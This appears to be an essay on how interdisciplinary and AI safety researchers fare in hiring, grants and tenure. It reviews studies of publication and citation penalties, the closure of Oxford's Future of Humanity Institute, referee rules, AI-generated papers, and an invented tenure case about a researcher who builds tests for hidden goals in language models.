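Leahey, Beckman and Stanko (2015), in *Prominent but Less Productive*, predicted that scientists who combine disciplines would publish less, because they have more to learn and their collaborators disagree about methods. They also expected these scientists to be cited more, because new combinations of ideas appeal to more readers. The study covered 854 scientists at 52 US research centres that work with industry, and about 32,000 of their publications up to 2005. A journal published the final version in 2017, and Leahey summarised the results in *The Perks and Perils of Interdisciplinary Research* (2018).

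The three measured how widely each scientist's references ranged across fields:

score = 1 − Σ *s*ᵢⱼ *p*ᵢ *p*ⱼ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of references to field *i*, *s*ᵢⱼ is how similar fields *i* and *j* are, from 0 to 1, and the sum covers every pair of fields, including each field with itself. Someone who splits their references equally between two fields with a similarity of 0.8, as civil and chemical engineering might have, scores 0.10. If the fields are as different as law and computer science, with a similarity of only 0.1, the score is 0.45. Earlier research put the average at 0.53 for electrical engineering and about 0.65 for biotechnology.

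A scientist whose score was 0.10 higher published 9.6% fewer papers over a career, after allowing for age and other factors, but had 6.2% more citations. Their citations also varied more from paper to paper. When the researchers counted fields without considering how different they were, scientists who drew on more fields published slightly more. The lower output therefore seems to come from combining distant fields, so somebody who works on both neural networks and liability law may publish less.

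Two other results are more encouraging for AI governance. The loss was smaller in fields that were becoming more interdisciplinary, as AI research probably is, and among scientists who kept working with the same people. Leahey and her colleagues also checked 711 articles at two journals, where the median review took 85 days, and found no sign that peer reviewers were slower with interdisciplinary work. Two journals are too few to rule out hostile reviewers elsewhere, but the finding suggests that much of the delay comes before submission.

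The pattern of fewer papers and more citations probably holds in AI governance too, but the percentages may not. About 80% of the scientists worked in science or engineering, and the rest in mathematics, computer science or social science. The data covered only journal articles indexed in one database, which would leave out most of a governance scholar's conference papers, books and reports.

Many governance scholars work more like people in the humanities, who usually write alone. Leahey and a colleague interviewed 18 tenured historians, philosophers and literary scholars who had won fellowships to train in a second discipline. 44% said the training had slowed their output, and 61% felt a lack of support. A philosopher who planned to study mathematics recalled a colleague joking, "Are you going to learn philosophy?" The interviewees already had tenure, but an assistant professor might hear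 the same joke from someone who will vote on their tenure.

### Getting hired and staying in research

Interdisciplinary researchers may have trouble when they are hired, before any tenure review. *Interdisciplinary PhDs face barriers to top university placement within their disciplines* (2025) covers 32,977 tenure-track professors who earned their doctorates after 2005 and got their first posts at 355 US universities. The doctoral research of those hired by top universities was less interdisciplinary on average, and so was that of the professors already working there. This could easily happen without open prejudice if search committees prefer research close to their own.

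The interdisciplinary researchers whom top universities did hire later published more than their colleagues. This seems to contradict Leahey's results, but these universities might have hired only exceptionally strong interdisciplinary candidates. The study also included only people who found a tenure-track post, so it can't show how many interdisciplinary PhDs failed to get one.

*Slow convergence* (Berkes, Marion and colleagues, 2024) tracked the publishing careers of 154,021 researchers who received biomedical PhDs between 1970 and 2013. It measured interdisciplinarity by the share of a paper's references that were to other disciplines. Half of the most interdisciplinary 1% had stopped publishing by the eighth year after the doctorate, while it took more than 20 years for half of the moderately interdisciplinary researchers to stop. The least interdisciplinary quarter also stopped earlier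 than the moderate group.

Berkes and colleagues point out that someone who has done a postdoc could be approaching a tenure review in year eight. But they had no data on tenure decisions, and counted a career as over when a researcher published nothing for five years. Their publication records came from PubMed, a biomedical database, so a biologist who moved to computer science journals could appear to have quit research. They also warn that other fields may differ.

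Another reason the figures apply poorly to AI governance is that a governance researcher who leaves a university for a regulator or a think tank could count as a failure by this measure. They would probably publish fewer journal articles, even though they may have more influence. The study is better evidence about staying in academia than about having a useful career.

Most of these researchers seem to have moved towards a moderate level of interdisciplinarity. Those who started out highly interdisciplinary became less so, particularly in the first few years after their doctorates, and specialists became broader. This would fit a strategy in which a governance scholar first builds a recognisable record in law or computer science and then adds the other. That strategy might have a drawback, because Berkes and colleagues found that researchers who started as specialists got a smaller citation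 benefit from writing interdisciplinary papers.

### Grant applications

Tenure rules that require grants could make matters worse. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, analysed all 18,476 proposals to an Australian government scheme from 2010 to 2014. The scheme funds basic research in every discipline, and applicants choose from 1,238 field codes and give each a percentage. Bromham and colleagues borrowed a measure of biodiversity from ecology to turn these codes into a score *d*, from 0 for a single field to 1 for an even split between very distant ones. The fitted chance of success was:

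chance = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(1.355 + 0.403*d*))

This gives 20.5% for a proposal in a single field, 17.4% for one halfway up the scale, and 14.7% for the most interdisciplinary. The pattern held in nearly all fields, and differences in the number of investigators or the type of university did not explain it.

Bromham and colleagues could not tell whether reviewers were unfair to interdisciplinary proposals or those proposals were weaker on average. Bammer argued in a commentary on the study, *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded*, that reviewers from one discipline may be ill-equipped to judge a plan to combine several. But an applicant who has to explain two fields in the usual number of pages may also write a vaguer proposal.

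The Australian results probably apply best to governance scholars who compete in general government schemes. A funder with a programme for AI governance can choose reviewers who know the field, and many philanthropists pay for such work because it crosses disciplines. Berkes and colleagues also cite research in which interdisciplinary scholars eventually won more funding than others, though this money would do little for an assistant professor's tenure case if it came after the vote.

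### Barriers that safety and ethics researchers report

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues provide more direct evidence in *Studying People to Study AI* (August 2026). They surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. Most participants came through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe & Ethical AI. Six interviewees did technical research, five sociotechnical research, four governance research and two normative research, such as ethics. Seven of the interviewees were students and three worked outside universities.

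The questions about barriers covered only research with human participants, such as interviews, surveys and experiments. That includes much sociotechnical work but excludes, for example, legal analysis of an AI statute. The table shows how much several barriers had affected people, on a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact).

| Barrier | Everyone | Governance | Technical |
|---|---|---|---|
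| Lack of time | 2.6 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| Lack of funding | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| Lack of collaborators | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Effect on publications | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Effect on career | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Governance researchers gave higher ratings throughout, but the samples were small and the differences between groups on these barriers could be chance.

The interviews show why time and money came first. One researcher lost a major grant and had to abandon a roughly $300,000 study of how people interact with AI. Another estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000. A department that compares the two by papers published per year will favour the second, even if nobody there objects to studying people.

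Career worries were low on average but serious for some. One student had trouble gaining credibility in both theoretical AI and human-computer interaction because the two fields publish differently. The student also feared that theorists would dismiss any human study as "'woman' research". Another student, whose supervisor cared only about improving benchmark scores and reaching AGI, planned to "shoehorn in the things that I think are important" while making the PhD look like ordinary AI research.

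The low average for career effects does not show that committees treat this work fairly. Bo and colleagues did not ask about tenure decisions, many participants were too junior to have faced one, and people who had already left the field were unlikely to be at the conference. They also think interviewees were probably more interested in human research than most. The study is good evidence that these obstacles exist, but it provides little evidence about how often they end a career.

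### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

A whole research group can also come into conflict with its host discipline. Bostrom founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005, and its staff came to include philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and social scientists. But it belonged administratively to the Faculty of Philosophy, which controlled its hiring. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

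In its closing statement, the institute blamed growing "administrative headwinds" in the faculty. It said the faculty had frozen its fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. Anders Sandberg, a researcher there for most of its history, wrote in a final report that the fast-moving institute had struggled with slow rules. Staff counted 308 emails to get one small grant into the institute's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. But Sandberg also accepted that the institute had put too little effort into university politics and its relationship with the faculty.

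The university gave a much shorter account. A spokesperson said that Oxford regularly considers how best to structure its research and had decided to close the institute after doing so. The university recognised the institute's contribution to an emerging field and expected researchers elsewhere in Oxford to continue the work. It did not explain the hiring freeze, so the most detailed account comes from one side.

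A clash over administration is a more plausible reason for the closure than the controversy over Bostrom's racist email, although the public evidence can't show whether the faculty also had doubts about the research. Bostrom sent the email in the 1990s and apologised for it in January 2023, and some outsiders suspected that it was connected to the closure. The controversy may have affected the final decision, but it can't explain a freeze that began in 2020.

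The institute closed despite its influence. Oxford submitted the institute's AI work as an impact case study for REF 2021 after the freeze had begun. The institute's AI governance group became an independent non-profit, GovAI, in 2021. This was not a tenure dispute, but someone considering a job at an interdisciplinary centre should find out which department can block hiring, hold up grants or let contracts lapse.

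### Agreements at hiring

The simplest protection for a joint appointment is a single tenure home, the department that holds the appointment and runs the tenure review. The other department contributes an assessment but has no veto, because a second veto can't improve a candidate's chances. If each department would approve 80% of such candidates and they judged independently, only 64% would win approval from both. The real figure would probably be higher, because a strong candidate tends to impress both departments.

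A single home also gives one discipline's standards more weight. The candidate should usually choose the department where their best work will count, even if the other is more prestigious. In the earlier example, the candidate would be at risk in either department under its ordinary rules.

A written agreement can change those rules before the candidate starts work. The candidate, both heads of department and the dean should all sign it. For the example, it might include this:

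> The law school is the tenure home. Both departments will count peer-reviewed conference papers and articles in student-edited law reviews. They expect about five conference papers and two law review articles by the tenure review, or an equivalent mix. Each department will nominate half of the external reviewers, and at least two reviewers must publish on both law and AI. Reviewers will compare citation counts only with those of work in the same field. The combined teaching and service load will not exceed the normal load for one department.

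Under these terms, the candidate who failed both departments' tests would meet the expected standard even without the policy article. The agreement should also say who pays the salary if one department withdraws, since heads of department change and budgets shrink. The tenure home should put a copy of the agreement in the dossier and send it to the external reviewers, who would otherwise apply their own department's standards.

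The agreement can help the department make its case at higher levels of review, because reviewers can't easily dismiss a standard set in the year of hiring as one invented to favor the candidate. But it doesn't oblige anyone to vote yes, and a university will rarely promise tenure in return for a set number of papers.

Another remedy is a mixed committee, where members from both departments can explain to each other why five conference papers is a respectable number or why a law article has only 15 citations. But the balance of the committee matters. Bo and colleagues found that sociotechnical researchers saw a larger advantage in human methods over alternatives such as automated benchmarks than technical researchers did. A committee of four computer scientists and one sociologist may still vote like a computer science department. Bromham and colleagues suggest looking for reviewers who have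 worked across several fields, and a committee could choose its members the same way.

### Hiring through an institute

Some universities create joint posts through a research institute. In October 2026, Penn State's Institute for Computational and Data Sciences announced 26 new "co-hires" in AI, adding to more than 30 from earlier rounds. *ICDS announces 26 co-hires in support of AI initiatives* (McIlwain, 2026) reports that each will have a dual appointment in a home unit and the institute. Some belong to a group formed with partners including the university's medical college and law school, so the scheme extends beyond computer science.

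This arrangement could suit a governance scholar, because the law school or another department can remain the home while the institute provides computing and technical colleagues. The scheme's next round is less promising, since it is for people in AI and materials, AI and health, and the foundations of AI. The announcement also doesn't specify whether the institute has any say in tenure. A candidate should get the institute's role in writing, especially because the scheme aims partly to win external funding, and an institute with a vote might give grants more weight than the home department would.

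No published study appears to have tested whether any of these remedies improves tenure rates. Leahey recommends revising tenure guidelines, educating committees and giving interdisciplinary scholars more time for research, and suggests that cluster hires may make these scholars less isolated. These are sensible responses to the problems she found, but she did not compare universities that had adopted them with universities that had not. The best indirect evidence is that scientists who worked repeatedly with the same collaborators lost less output, so an institute with stable membership might help.

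Some evidence also suggests that support from university leaders is not enough. Berkes and colleagues cite research in which it led to more grant applications but apparently not to more interdisciplinary publications. It will take years to learn from Penn State's new co-hires, because those who start as assistant professors will probably not face a tenure vote until the early 2030s. Some earlier co-hires may already have faced one, so an applicant could ask how many came up for tenure, how many got it, and how their home departments counted work done with the institute.

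## Judging a safety researcher's case as a committee

Members of a tenure committee may never have read a paper on AI safety before they have to judge a candidate who works on it. They need to decide whom to compare the candidate with, choose referees, read some of the work, weigh any work that isn't a paper, and explain their conclusion to people who know even less about the field.

### Whom to compare the candidate with

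A committee learns little from comparing a researcher who studies how to detect hidden goals in language models with others on the same topic, because as few as five people may work on it. Comparing the researcher with everyone in machine learning isn't much better, since most of those people work on topics with far more readers. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign requires departments to state the expectations they used to judge a candidate's research, so a committee there can't leave the comparison vague.

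A sensible committee would compare the candidate both with everyone who works on the same problem and with people who recently won tenure in the nearest established area, such as machine learning security. The first comparison shows whether the candidate leads the topic, and the second shows whether the work meets the department's usual standard. Citation comparisons should use the same groups. The committee should choose the groups before any letters arrive, because otherwise members can pick whichever group supports the vote they already want.

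### Finding referees

Many experts in narrow safety research work at companies or have written papers with the candidate, so the pool of eligible referees depends heavily on how strictly a university defines "arm's-length".

The University of Michigan College of Engineering's *Promotion and Tenure Guidelines* (2023) allow referees from industry and government, who "should hold a stature in the field at least commensurate with the rank considered". The college requires at least five letters from people who have not worked closely with the candidate. A major collaborator can write a letter only in addition to these, and readers may discount it because the collaborator's own reputation depends on the work.

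Temple University set stricter rules. *Addendum to Presidential Guidelines for the Review of Tenure and Promotion*, by its provost, Epps (2017), requires seven letters for tenure, of which "no more than two may come from outside academia". Referees should be independent, with "no co-authors, mentors, and co-PIs" (people who lead a grant together). Only two letters may come from outside the United States, which makes it hard to use experts in Britain or Canada. Departments can ask for exceptions.

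Co-authors can stay ineligible as external reviewers for years. The University of Arizona's *Independent External Reviewer Letters* (2025) rules out anyone who has written an article, an abstract or a grant proposal with the candidate in the past five years. The University of Michigan's *Faculty Promotion Guidelines* for 2021–22 used a ten-year period. A candidate who joined a 25-author paper in 2024 would lose 24 possible reviewers until 2029 under the first rule and until 2034 under the second.

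Suppose 40 people in the United States could assess a candidate's work. If 16 of them work outside universities, another eight are the candidate's recent co-authors and another six are too junior, ten eligible reviewers remain. Temple's committee needs at least five letters from academics, so if half the people it asks agree, it has to ask all ten. If a longer ban on co-authors removed two more, the committee could expect only four letters.

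Committees can find more referees by asking specialists in neighbouring fields to judge part of the work. A computer security professor can assess an attack on a language model, and a statistician can assess the design of an experiment. Committees should specify in each request which part the referee is to judge.

Industry referees often know better than academics whether a method works on real systems, but may not know what a university expects for tenure. UT Austin's *Selecting External Reviewers* treats an industry expert as someone who lacks the normal qualifications but whom a committee may still want to consult. Under an older version of Illinois's rules, included in the Association of Research Libraries' *SPEC Kit 293*, departments were to limit letters from industry and not count them towards the required four. Candidates at Illinois can now choose a pathway for publicly engaged research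 in which two of the five required letters come from outside academia and carry the same weight as the others. They must choose it at least two years before submitting their file, so a safety researcher would need to decide by about the fourth year.

A referee's employer can also gain or lose from the candidate's findings. Michigan State University's *Faculty Handbook* requires departments to ask referees about potential conflicts of interest, which seems especially important when the candidate has tested a model built by the referee's company.

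### How much to trust the letters

In *External review letters in academic promotion and tenure decisions* (2024), Madera, Spitzmueller and colleagues coded the language of 995 letters about 195 candidates at one research-intensive US university. Some features of the language were associated with how departments and the university committee voted, but these features were more strongly related to who had written the letter than to the candidate's productivity or gender. According to UC Merced's *New Study Suggests Chance Plays a Bigger Role Than One Might Think* (2024), the writer's gender and the prestige of the writer's university mattered more to how favourable a letter was than the quality of the candidate's research did.

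The letters may still be useful. Productivity and citations are imperfect measures of quality, so the writers may have noticed things that the researchers could not measure. Prestigious scholars may also be more willing to write for strong candidates. Even so, the finding is a good reason not to judge a safety researcher by where the referees work, especially when the candidate had little say in who wrote.

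An older study, Schmader, Whitehead and Wysocki (2007), analysed 886 recommendation letters for applicants to faculty posts in chemistry and biochemistry at one US university. The letters for men and women were mostly alike, but those for men contained more words such as "outstanding". Neither study covered AI safety.

Madera's team suggests asking referees specific questions and standardising the answers, because structured job interviews predict performance better than unstructured ones. For a safety researcher, a committee could ask each referee to name the most important claim in the selected papers, say whether the evidence supports it, describe its most serious weakness and identify the candidate's own contribution. Nobody seems to have tested whether this improves tenure decisions. Some universities also restrict changes to the standard request they send referees. At the University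 of Arizona, a department needs a dean's permission to change it.

### Money, access and co-authors from AI companies

Many safety researchers study commercial models, and the company that makes a model may also pay for the research, provide early access or supply co-authors. The conflict-of-interest rules in Illinois's tenure procedure cover referees and voters but not a candidate's research funding. Universities usually ask about such funding under separate research policies, so a tenure committee may not know about it without asking.

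A professor who depends on a company for money or for early access to its next model has a reason to avoid results that embarrass the company. Company co-authors may also need their employer's approval to publish.

Medicine has much better evidence than AI on how company funding affects research. A 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues found that company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices were about 27% more likely than other studies to report favourable results. The figure may not carry over to AI safety, where some companies pay researchers to find faults in their models, though a company could still prefer faults that it can fix before release.

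If the candidate discloses these ties, the committee can choose referees who don't share them and look for independent replications. But disclosure can't reveal a study that the candidate never started for fear of losing access, and it doesn't let anyone else test a private model. It can also make matters worse. In an experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), people advised others on the value of a jar of coins and earned more if the others guessed too high. Advisers who had to disclose this gave more biased advice, and the people they advised didn't discount it enough.

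If a candidate did research with an AI company, the committee should ask who could delay or block publication, whether the candidate has published anything unwelcome to the company, and whether the main results hold on a model that anyone can use. It shouldn't dismiss all such work, since outsiders can't study an unreleased model any other way, but it should give less weight to results that nobody can check.

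### Reading papers that AI could have written

A committee could once assume that a long list of good papers had taken a lot of knowledge and effort. *Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) argues that reviewers can no longer treat clear, thorough writing as a sign of careful thought, because AI can write competent academic prose. Reference letters have the same problem, so a committee should look in them for specific criticisms and comparisons rather than fluent praise.

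*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) argues that nobody should use publication counts in hiring or promotion. It claims that a researcher with a few AI subscriptions can produce material for more papers in a few weeks than a typical researcher in the fields it covers publishes in years. The problem is clearest so far in mathematics. According to *Hostages* (2026), some mathematics journals have temporarily stopped taking submissions because AI has helped to produce so many. A theorist whose safety work is mathematical could therefore have trouble finding a journal to review a finished paper before the tenure vote.

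The University of Oxford's *Oxford Computer Science Faculty Hiring* page advertises two permanent posts starting in September 2027 and includes a note on how the department plans to respond to the growing use of AI in mathematical research, including theoretical computer science. The panel will not assess applicants by "merely looking at journal metrics or counting papers", and it can give credit for "contributing new understanding when results have been obtained by other people or companies beforehand".

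A safety theorist could therefore get credit for explaining why a proof found by a company's AI system works, or what it implies for real models. Applications close in December 2026, so it is too early to know whether the panel will choose differently as a result. The note also doesn't specify how the panel will recognise new understanding.

A committee can ask candidates to explain their work. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) lists interviews and the ability to defend ideas among the established ways of judging researchers, but says that nobody yet knows how to evaluate people who trained in AI-driven research. Hiring committees already interview finalists. Tenure committees mostly work from a file, but they could invite the candidate to give a seminar on one selected paper and ask what would happen if an assumption failed. An expert who relied on AI for routine steps should be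 able to answer, but someone who left all the work to AI probably couldn't.

If a committee plans to test applicants, they need to know years in advance. *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI* (2026) models applicants who decide how to study and recruiters who see both a publication list and a test result. Each side's best choice depends on the other's. If recruiters reward only papers, applicants have less reason to spend time understanding what their AI tools produce.

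Early-career mathematicians already worry about how AI will affect hiring. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions, conducted in September and early October 2026. Of those who answered the question, 69.9% said they had become less likely to continue in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. One respondent feared that employers would expect "dozens of papers" from people who didn't fully understand them. Another asked how hiring committees would recognise ability if AI could replicate the applicant's papers. A third expected a struggle between people who could afford the most powerful models and people who couldn't. Among those who explained how they paid for AI subscriptions, 62% used at least some of their own money.

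This evidence comes from another field and concerns what junior researchers fear, not how committees behave. Most respondents were pure mathematicians in the United States. The survey spread through departments and word of mouth, and Brandenberger and colleagues say it should not count as rigorous data collection. AI safety also includes experiments and interviews, which AI can't do as easily as it can write a proof. But committees that hire safety theorists will face the same doubts.

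AI should also change which contributions are scarce. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) warns that if AI proofs become abundant, they will accumulate faster than people can verify them or write them up clearly. A safety researcher who finds an error in a widely used AI-generated proof may then do more for the field than one who adds another proof. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes such checking as a large and under-recognised contribution, but offers no settled way to reward it.

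### Reforms that replace counting with reading

Before AI made counting papers so unreliable, two international reforms had already asked committees to read research. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment, which came out of a meeting of cell biologists and was published in 2013, tells universities not to judge individual researchers by journal impact factors and asks them to consider datasets and software. Members of the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment, a mainly European group whose founding agreement dates from 2022, commit to relying mostly on expert judgement, using numbers only as support, and recognising a wider range of work.

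The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment is best known for its rule against judging researchers by journal impact factors. That rule does little for computer scientists, because conferences have no impact factor. A department could follow it and still judge candidates by how many NeurIPS papers they have. The provision on datasets and software should help safety researchers more, since they can cite it to argue for including benchmarks.

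Utrecht University announced in 2021 that it would stop using impact factors in hiring and promotion. More than 150 Dutch academics objected in an open letter, arguing that this would make decisions more arbitrary and hurt young researchers. The change shows that a university will rewrite its rules, but no published study appears to show that either reform changed who got hired or tenured. McKiernan and colleagues found that many North American universities still supported impact factors in their tenure documents years after the declaration.

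Reading also takes time. If five committee members each spend three hours on each of four papers, they need 60 hours in total for one tenure case. Reading just two papers from each of 300 job applicants, at two hours a paper, would take one person 1,200 hours, so hiring committees can do this only for shortlisted applicants.

Some tenure procedures already require committee members to read the candidate's work. The University of Michigan College of Engineering tells them to read the most important publications, and the candidate selects four or five papers or other products for the referees. Illinois usually expects the department to concentrate on at least two works, and the people who write its research evaluation are not allowed to consult the external letters. That restriction is useful in a small field, where a few referees may share the same enthusiasms.

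### Unusual outputs and recorded reasons

The University of Michigan's *Guidelines for Faculty Promotions* for 2026–27 ask for as much scrutiny of non-traditional work as of traditional work. A committee should therefore try some of a benchmark's questions, just as it would read a paper, and also check who uses the benchmark. If a project had dozens of authors, Illinois lets the department ask a team member to describe the candidate's role, if the candidate agrees.

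The committee then has to explain its vote. The University of Michigan wants the dean's letter to evaluate the case, not advocate for it, and to discuss strengths, weaknesses and negative votes. The letter must also give the vote totals and summarise the reasons for any recusals. Illinois requires department heads to comment on how many potential referees declined and why. The explanation is especially important for safety researchers. Six refusals might suggest that nobody respects the candidate, but a note that four of the six were recent co-authors would remove most of the suspicion.

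### One case from dossier to vote

In this invented case, an assistant professor of computer science comes up for tenure in autumn 2026. The candidate studies how to tell whether a language model has a hidden goal, and a company that develops such models has given $300,000 towards the work. The company can read drafts for 30 days before publication but can't block them. The six-person committee compares the candidate with people who recently won tenure in machine learning security, then reads four papers.

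| Paper | What the committee finds | Its judgement |
|---|---|---|
| A test for hidden goals, 2023 | It was right about 37 of 40 models, all made in the same way. When other researchers tried 20 models made differently, it was right about 11. | A good idea, but the candidate claimed too much |
| A study of the company's unreleased model, 2024 | Nobody outside the company can repeat it. | Little weight |
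| An improved test, 2025 | The candidate explained the earlier failure. The new test was right about 50 of 60 models made in three ways, a third of them by other groups. | Excellent |
| A theorem on the limits of such tests, 2026 | An AI system found the proof. The candidate asked the question and explained in a seminar which assumption mattered. | Good, mainly for the question and explanation |

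One member wants to reject the case because no one has shown that a commercial model has a dangerous long-term goal. That might be a reason to doubt the candidate's predictions about future AI, but the papers don't depend on those predictions. They report whether a test can find goals that researchers deliberately put into models, and the committee can check that. The test would also be useful for finding hidden behaviour planted by an attacker, which is already a familiar problem in computer security.

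Another member makes the opposite mistake of wanting to overlook the 2023 paper's faults because the topic is so important. The paper's test was right 55% of the time on new models, barely better than a coin toss if half of them had hidden goals. If the topic is important, the fault is worse, because a company might trust the test and release a dangerous model. The candidate deserves credit for correcting the problem in 2025, but not for the original claim.

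The committee votes four to one for tenure, with one recusal, and records its reasons:

> We recommend tenure mainly because of the 2025 paper, which is as good as the best work by recently tenured researchers in machine learning security. The 2026 theorem adds an important question and a clear explanation, but we give the candidate no credit for finding the proof. The 2023 paper claimed more than its evidence supported. We gave little weight to the 2024 study because outsiders cannot repeat it. The candidate's funder makes the model used in that study, but the 2025 results come from models that anyone can download. We asked 12 people for letters and received seven. Three of the five who declined were recent co-authors, one was on leave and one gave no reason. The member who voted no thought that one excellent paper and one good one were too few. The sixth member shares a grant with the candidate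 and took no part.

Later reviewers can weigh the dissenting member's reason, unlike the first objection to the topic. If the candidate had never written the 2025 paper, the committee should have voted no, no matter how worried its members were about hidden goals. A candidate with equally good papers on an ordinary security problem should get the same vote.

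## Using tenure for unpopular or long-term AI risk research

Tenure in principle frees professors to work on whatever they like, but the evidence that they use it for unpopular or long-term research is mixed. The usual argument for tenure, much of which is plausible, is that assistant professors avoid such research even when it is valuable, because they could lose their jobs if a project fails. Tenured professors don't face that danger, so the argument predicts that they will take the work on. If it is right, they are the natural people to study AI risks that their colleagues think far-fetched, or problems that may take a decade to solve.

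### What tenure is for

The *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure*, which the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) agreed with an association of colleges, calls tenure "a means to certain ends". These are "freedom of teaching and research and of extramural activities", such as speaking in public as a citizen, and enough economic security to attract able people to the profession. Many American universities have written similar terms into their own rules, though the statement isn't a law.

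Under the statement, probation should last at most seven years. After that, a university should dismiss a professor only for adequate cause or because of a genuine financial emergency. If the facts are in dispute, the professor should get written charges and a hearing. A charge of incompetence requires testimony from other scholars. A university that wanted to dismiss a professor for studying an unfashionable topic would have to give a reason that those scholars could examine.

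The AAUP also said that assistant professors should have the same academic freedom as everyone else. This is much harder to enforce, because a department that dislikes an assistant professor's topic can deny them tenure instead of dismissing them. It can decide that the work falls short of the standard, and outsiders will rarely know whether the topic influenced the vote.

### Do assistant professors avoid risky research?

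Experts sometimes reject research that turns out to be important. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. Reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put nearly all his effort into the third and later shared a Nobel Prize for work based on it. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso tell this story in *Incentives and Creativity* (2009) but warn that it may not be typical. People rarely write about professors who ignored their reviewers and spent ten years on a project that failed.

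Safety papers are now common at the main AI conferences, so tenure is probably most useful for the parts of the field that are still small or slow, such as agent foundations, and for research that embarrasses companies whose funding a department depends on.

The evidence that assistant professors avoid risky work is mostly anecdotal. They are commonly told to keep their research mainstream, according to *Physics Today*, though the astronomer Meg Urry says that colleagues may then criticise them for not having changed their field. Some people succeed by ignoring the advice. In *Choose Your Weapon* (2023), an essay for academics worried about competition from AI companies, Togelius and Yannakakis attribute their rapid promotion partly to choosing a niche, AI for video games. Krueger, Steinhardt and Hadfield-Menell all worked on AI safety in the narrow sense before they had tenure.

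An unusual topic can help an assistant professor if other academics come to value it before the tenure review. Slow research is a bigger problem, because a project that needs eight years will produce little by a review in the sixth year, even if everyone in the department admires it. Original papers may take even longer to attract citations.

### How research changes after tenure

*Tenure and research trajectories* (Tripodi et al., 2025) followed more than 12,000 US professors in 15 disciplines and found that publication rates rose steeply on the tenure track and peaked just before tenure. *Is Tenure a Golden Age for Research?*, a Kellogg Insight article about the study, reports that output then usually fell suddenly in fields without laboratories, such as mathematics and business, but mostly stayed steady in laboratory fields such as biology and medicine. The overall pattern was the same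 however long a professor had taken to get tenure, so age alone doesn't explain it.

One likely reason for the difference is that a biologist with tenure still has to renew grants and help students publish, while a mathematician can slow down. In computer science, a professor who trains and tests models runs a group much like a biologist's, whereas a safety theorist may work alone. Tenure probably changes the theorist's behaviour more, for better or worse.

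Tripodi and colleagues also found that professors produced more novel work after tenure, but fewer highly cited papers. This supports the argument that tenure encourages people to explore, though it also suggests that much of the resulting work isn't influential.

Brogaard, Engelberg and Van Wesep (2018), in *Do Economists Swing for the Fences after Tenure?*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They counted the papers in leading journals by 980 economics and finance professors who had worked at top-50 US departments, from five years before each professor's tenure to ten years after. They called a paper a "homerun" if it was among the 10% most cited of its year and a "bomb" if it was among the 10% least cited.

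Professors' output of both papers and homeruns peaked around the time of tenure. Ten years later, they were publishing about 40% fewer papers and about 55% fewer homeruns a year. Some early decline is expected because people tend to get tenure just after an unusually good run. But the decline continued long after that run should have ended, and bombs became 35% more common between the second and tenth years after tenure. Professors who had started at elite departments showed the same pattern.

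Extra committee work doesn't explain this decline well. A busy professor would presumably drop the least promising projects first, which should raise the share of homeruns, but that share fell from 20% of papers to 15%. Brogaard and colleagues also checked whether tenured professors were branching out to new co-authors, journals and subject areas, and found no sign of it. They concluded that economists take fewer risks after tenure.

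That conclusion is less certain than the figures behind it, because ambitious research can also produce fewer successes. Citations alone can't show whether a professor has become bolder or stopped trying. For example, ten safe projects might lead to ten papers, two of them homeruns, while ten risky projects might lead to only six papers, with one homerun and three that nobody cites. The risky projects would produce 40% fewer papers, half as many homeruns and more bombs, which is close to what happened to the economists.

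The two studies also measured changes in research direction differently. Brogaard and colleagues sorted journals into about a dozen broad areas, so an economist who pursued a strange idea with the same co-authors in the same journal would not have counted as branching out. Tripodi and colleagues covered far more people and fields and measured the novelty of the research, so their result is the better guide to whether professors explore more after tenure. But novel research is not necessarily unpopular, and neither study measured whether professors took up topics their colleagues disliked.

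### Long grants that tolerate failure

Tenure protects a professor's job, but most experiments also need money. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared two ways of funding American life scientists. The typical NIH grant lasted three to five years, paid for a specific project and was hard to renew after a failure. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a non-profit, typically funded a scientist for five years at a time, usually renewed at least once, and let the scientist drop projects that weren't working. If HHMI decided not to renew, it kept paying for two more years while the scientist looked for other money.

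Azoulay and colleagues followed 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) appointed from 1993 to 1995, and compared them with 393 winners of prizes for young scientists in the same fields. Because HHMI had chosen exceptional people, they gave more weight to prizewinners with similar records and compared how each group's output changed. They estimated that HHMI's support increased a scientist's publications by 39% and nearly doubled the number in the most cited 1%.

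The HHMI scientists also had more flops than the prizewinners, publishing 35% more papers that did worse than any of their own earlier work. One would expect both more big successes and more flops from people taking bigger risks. The topics of the HHMI scientists' papers also changed more than the prizewinners' did. The economists had more flops after tenure but not more big successes.

| | Tripodi and colleagues | Brogaard and colleagues | Azoulay and colleagues |
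|---|---|---|---|
| People studied | Over 12,000 US professors | 980 economics and finance professors | 73 HHMI scientists and 393 prizewinners |
| What changed | Tenure | Tenure | Long, flexible funding |
| Papers published | Steady in laboratory fields, fewer in others | Fewer | More |
| Highly cited papers | Fewer | Fewer | Many more |
| New directions | More | No sign of more | More |

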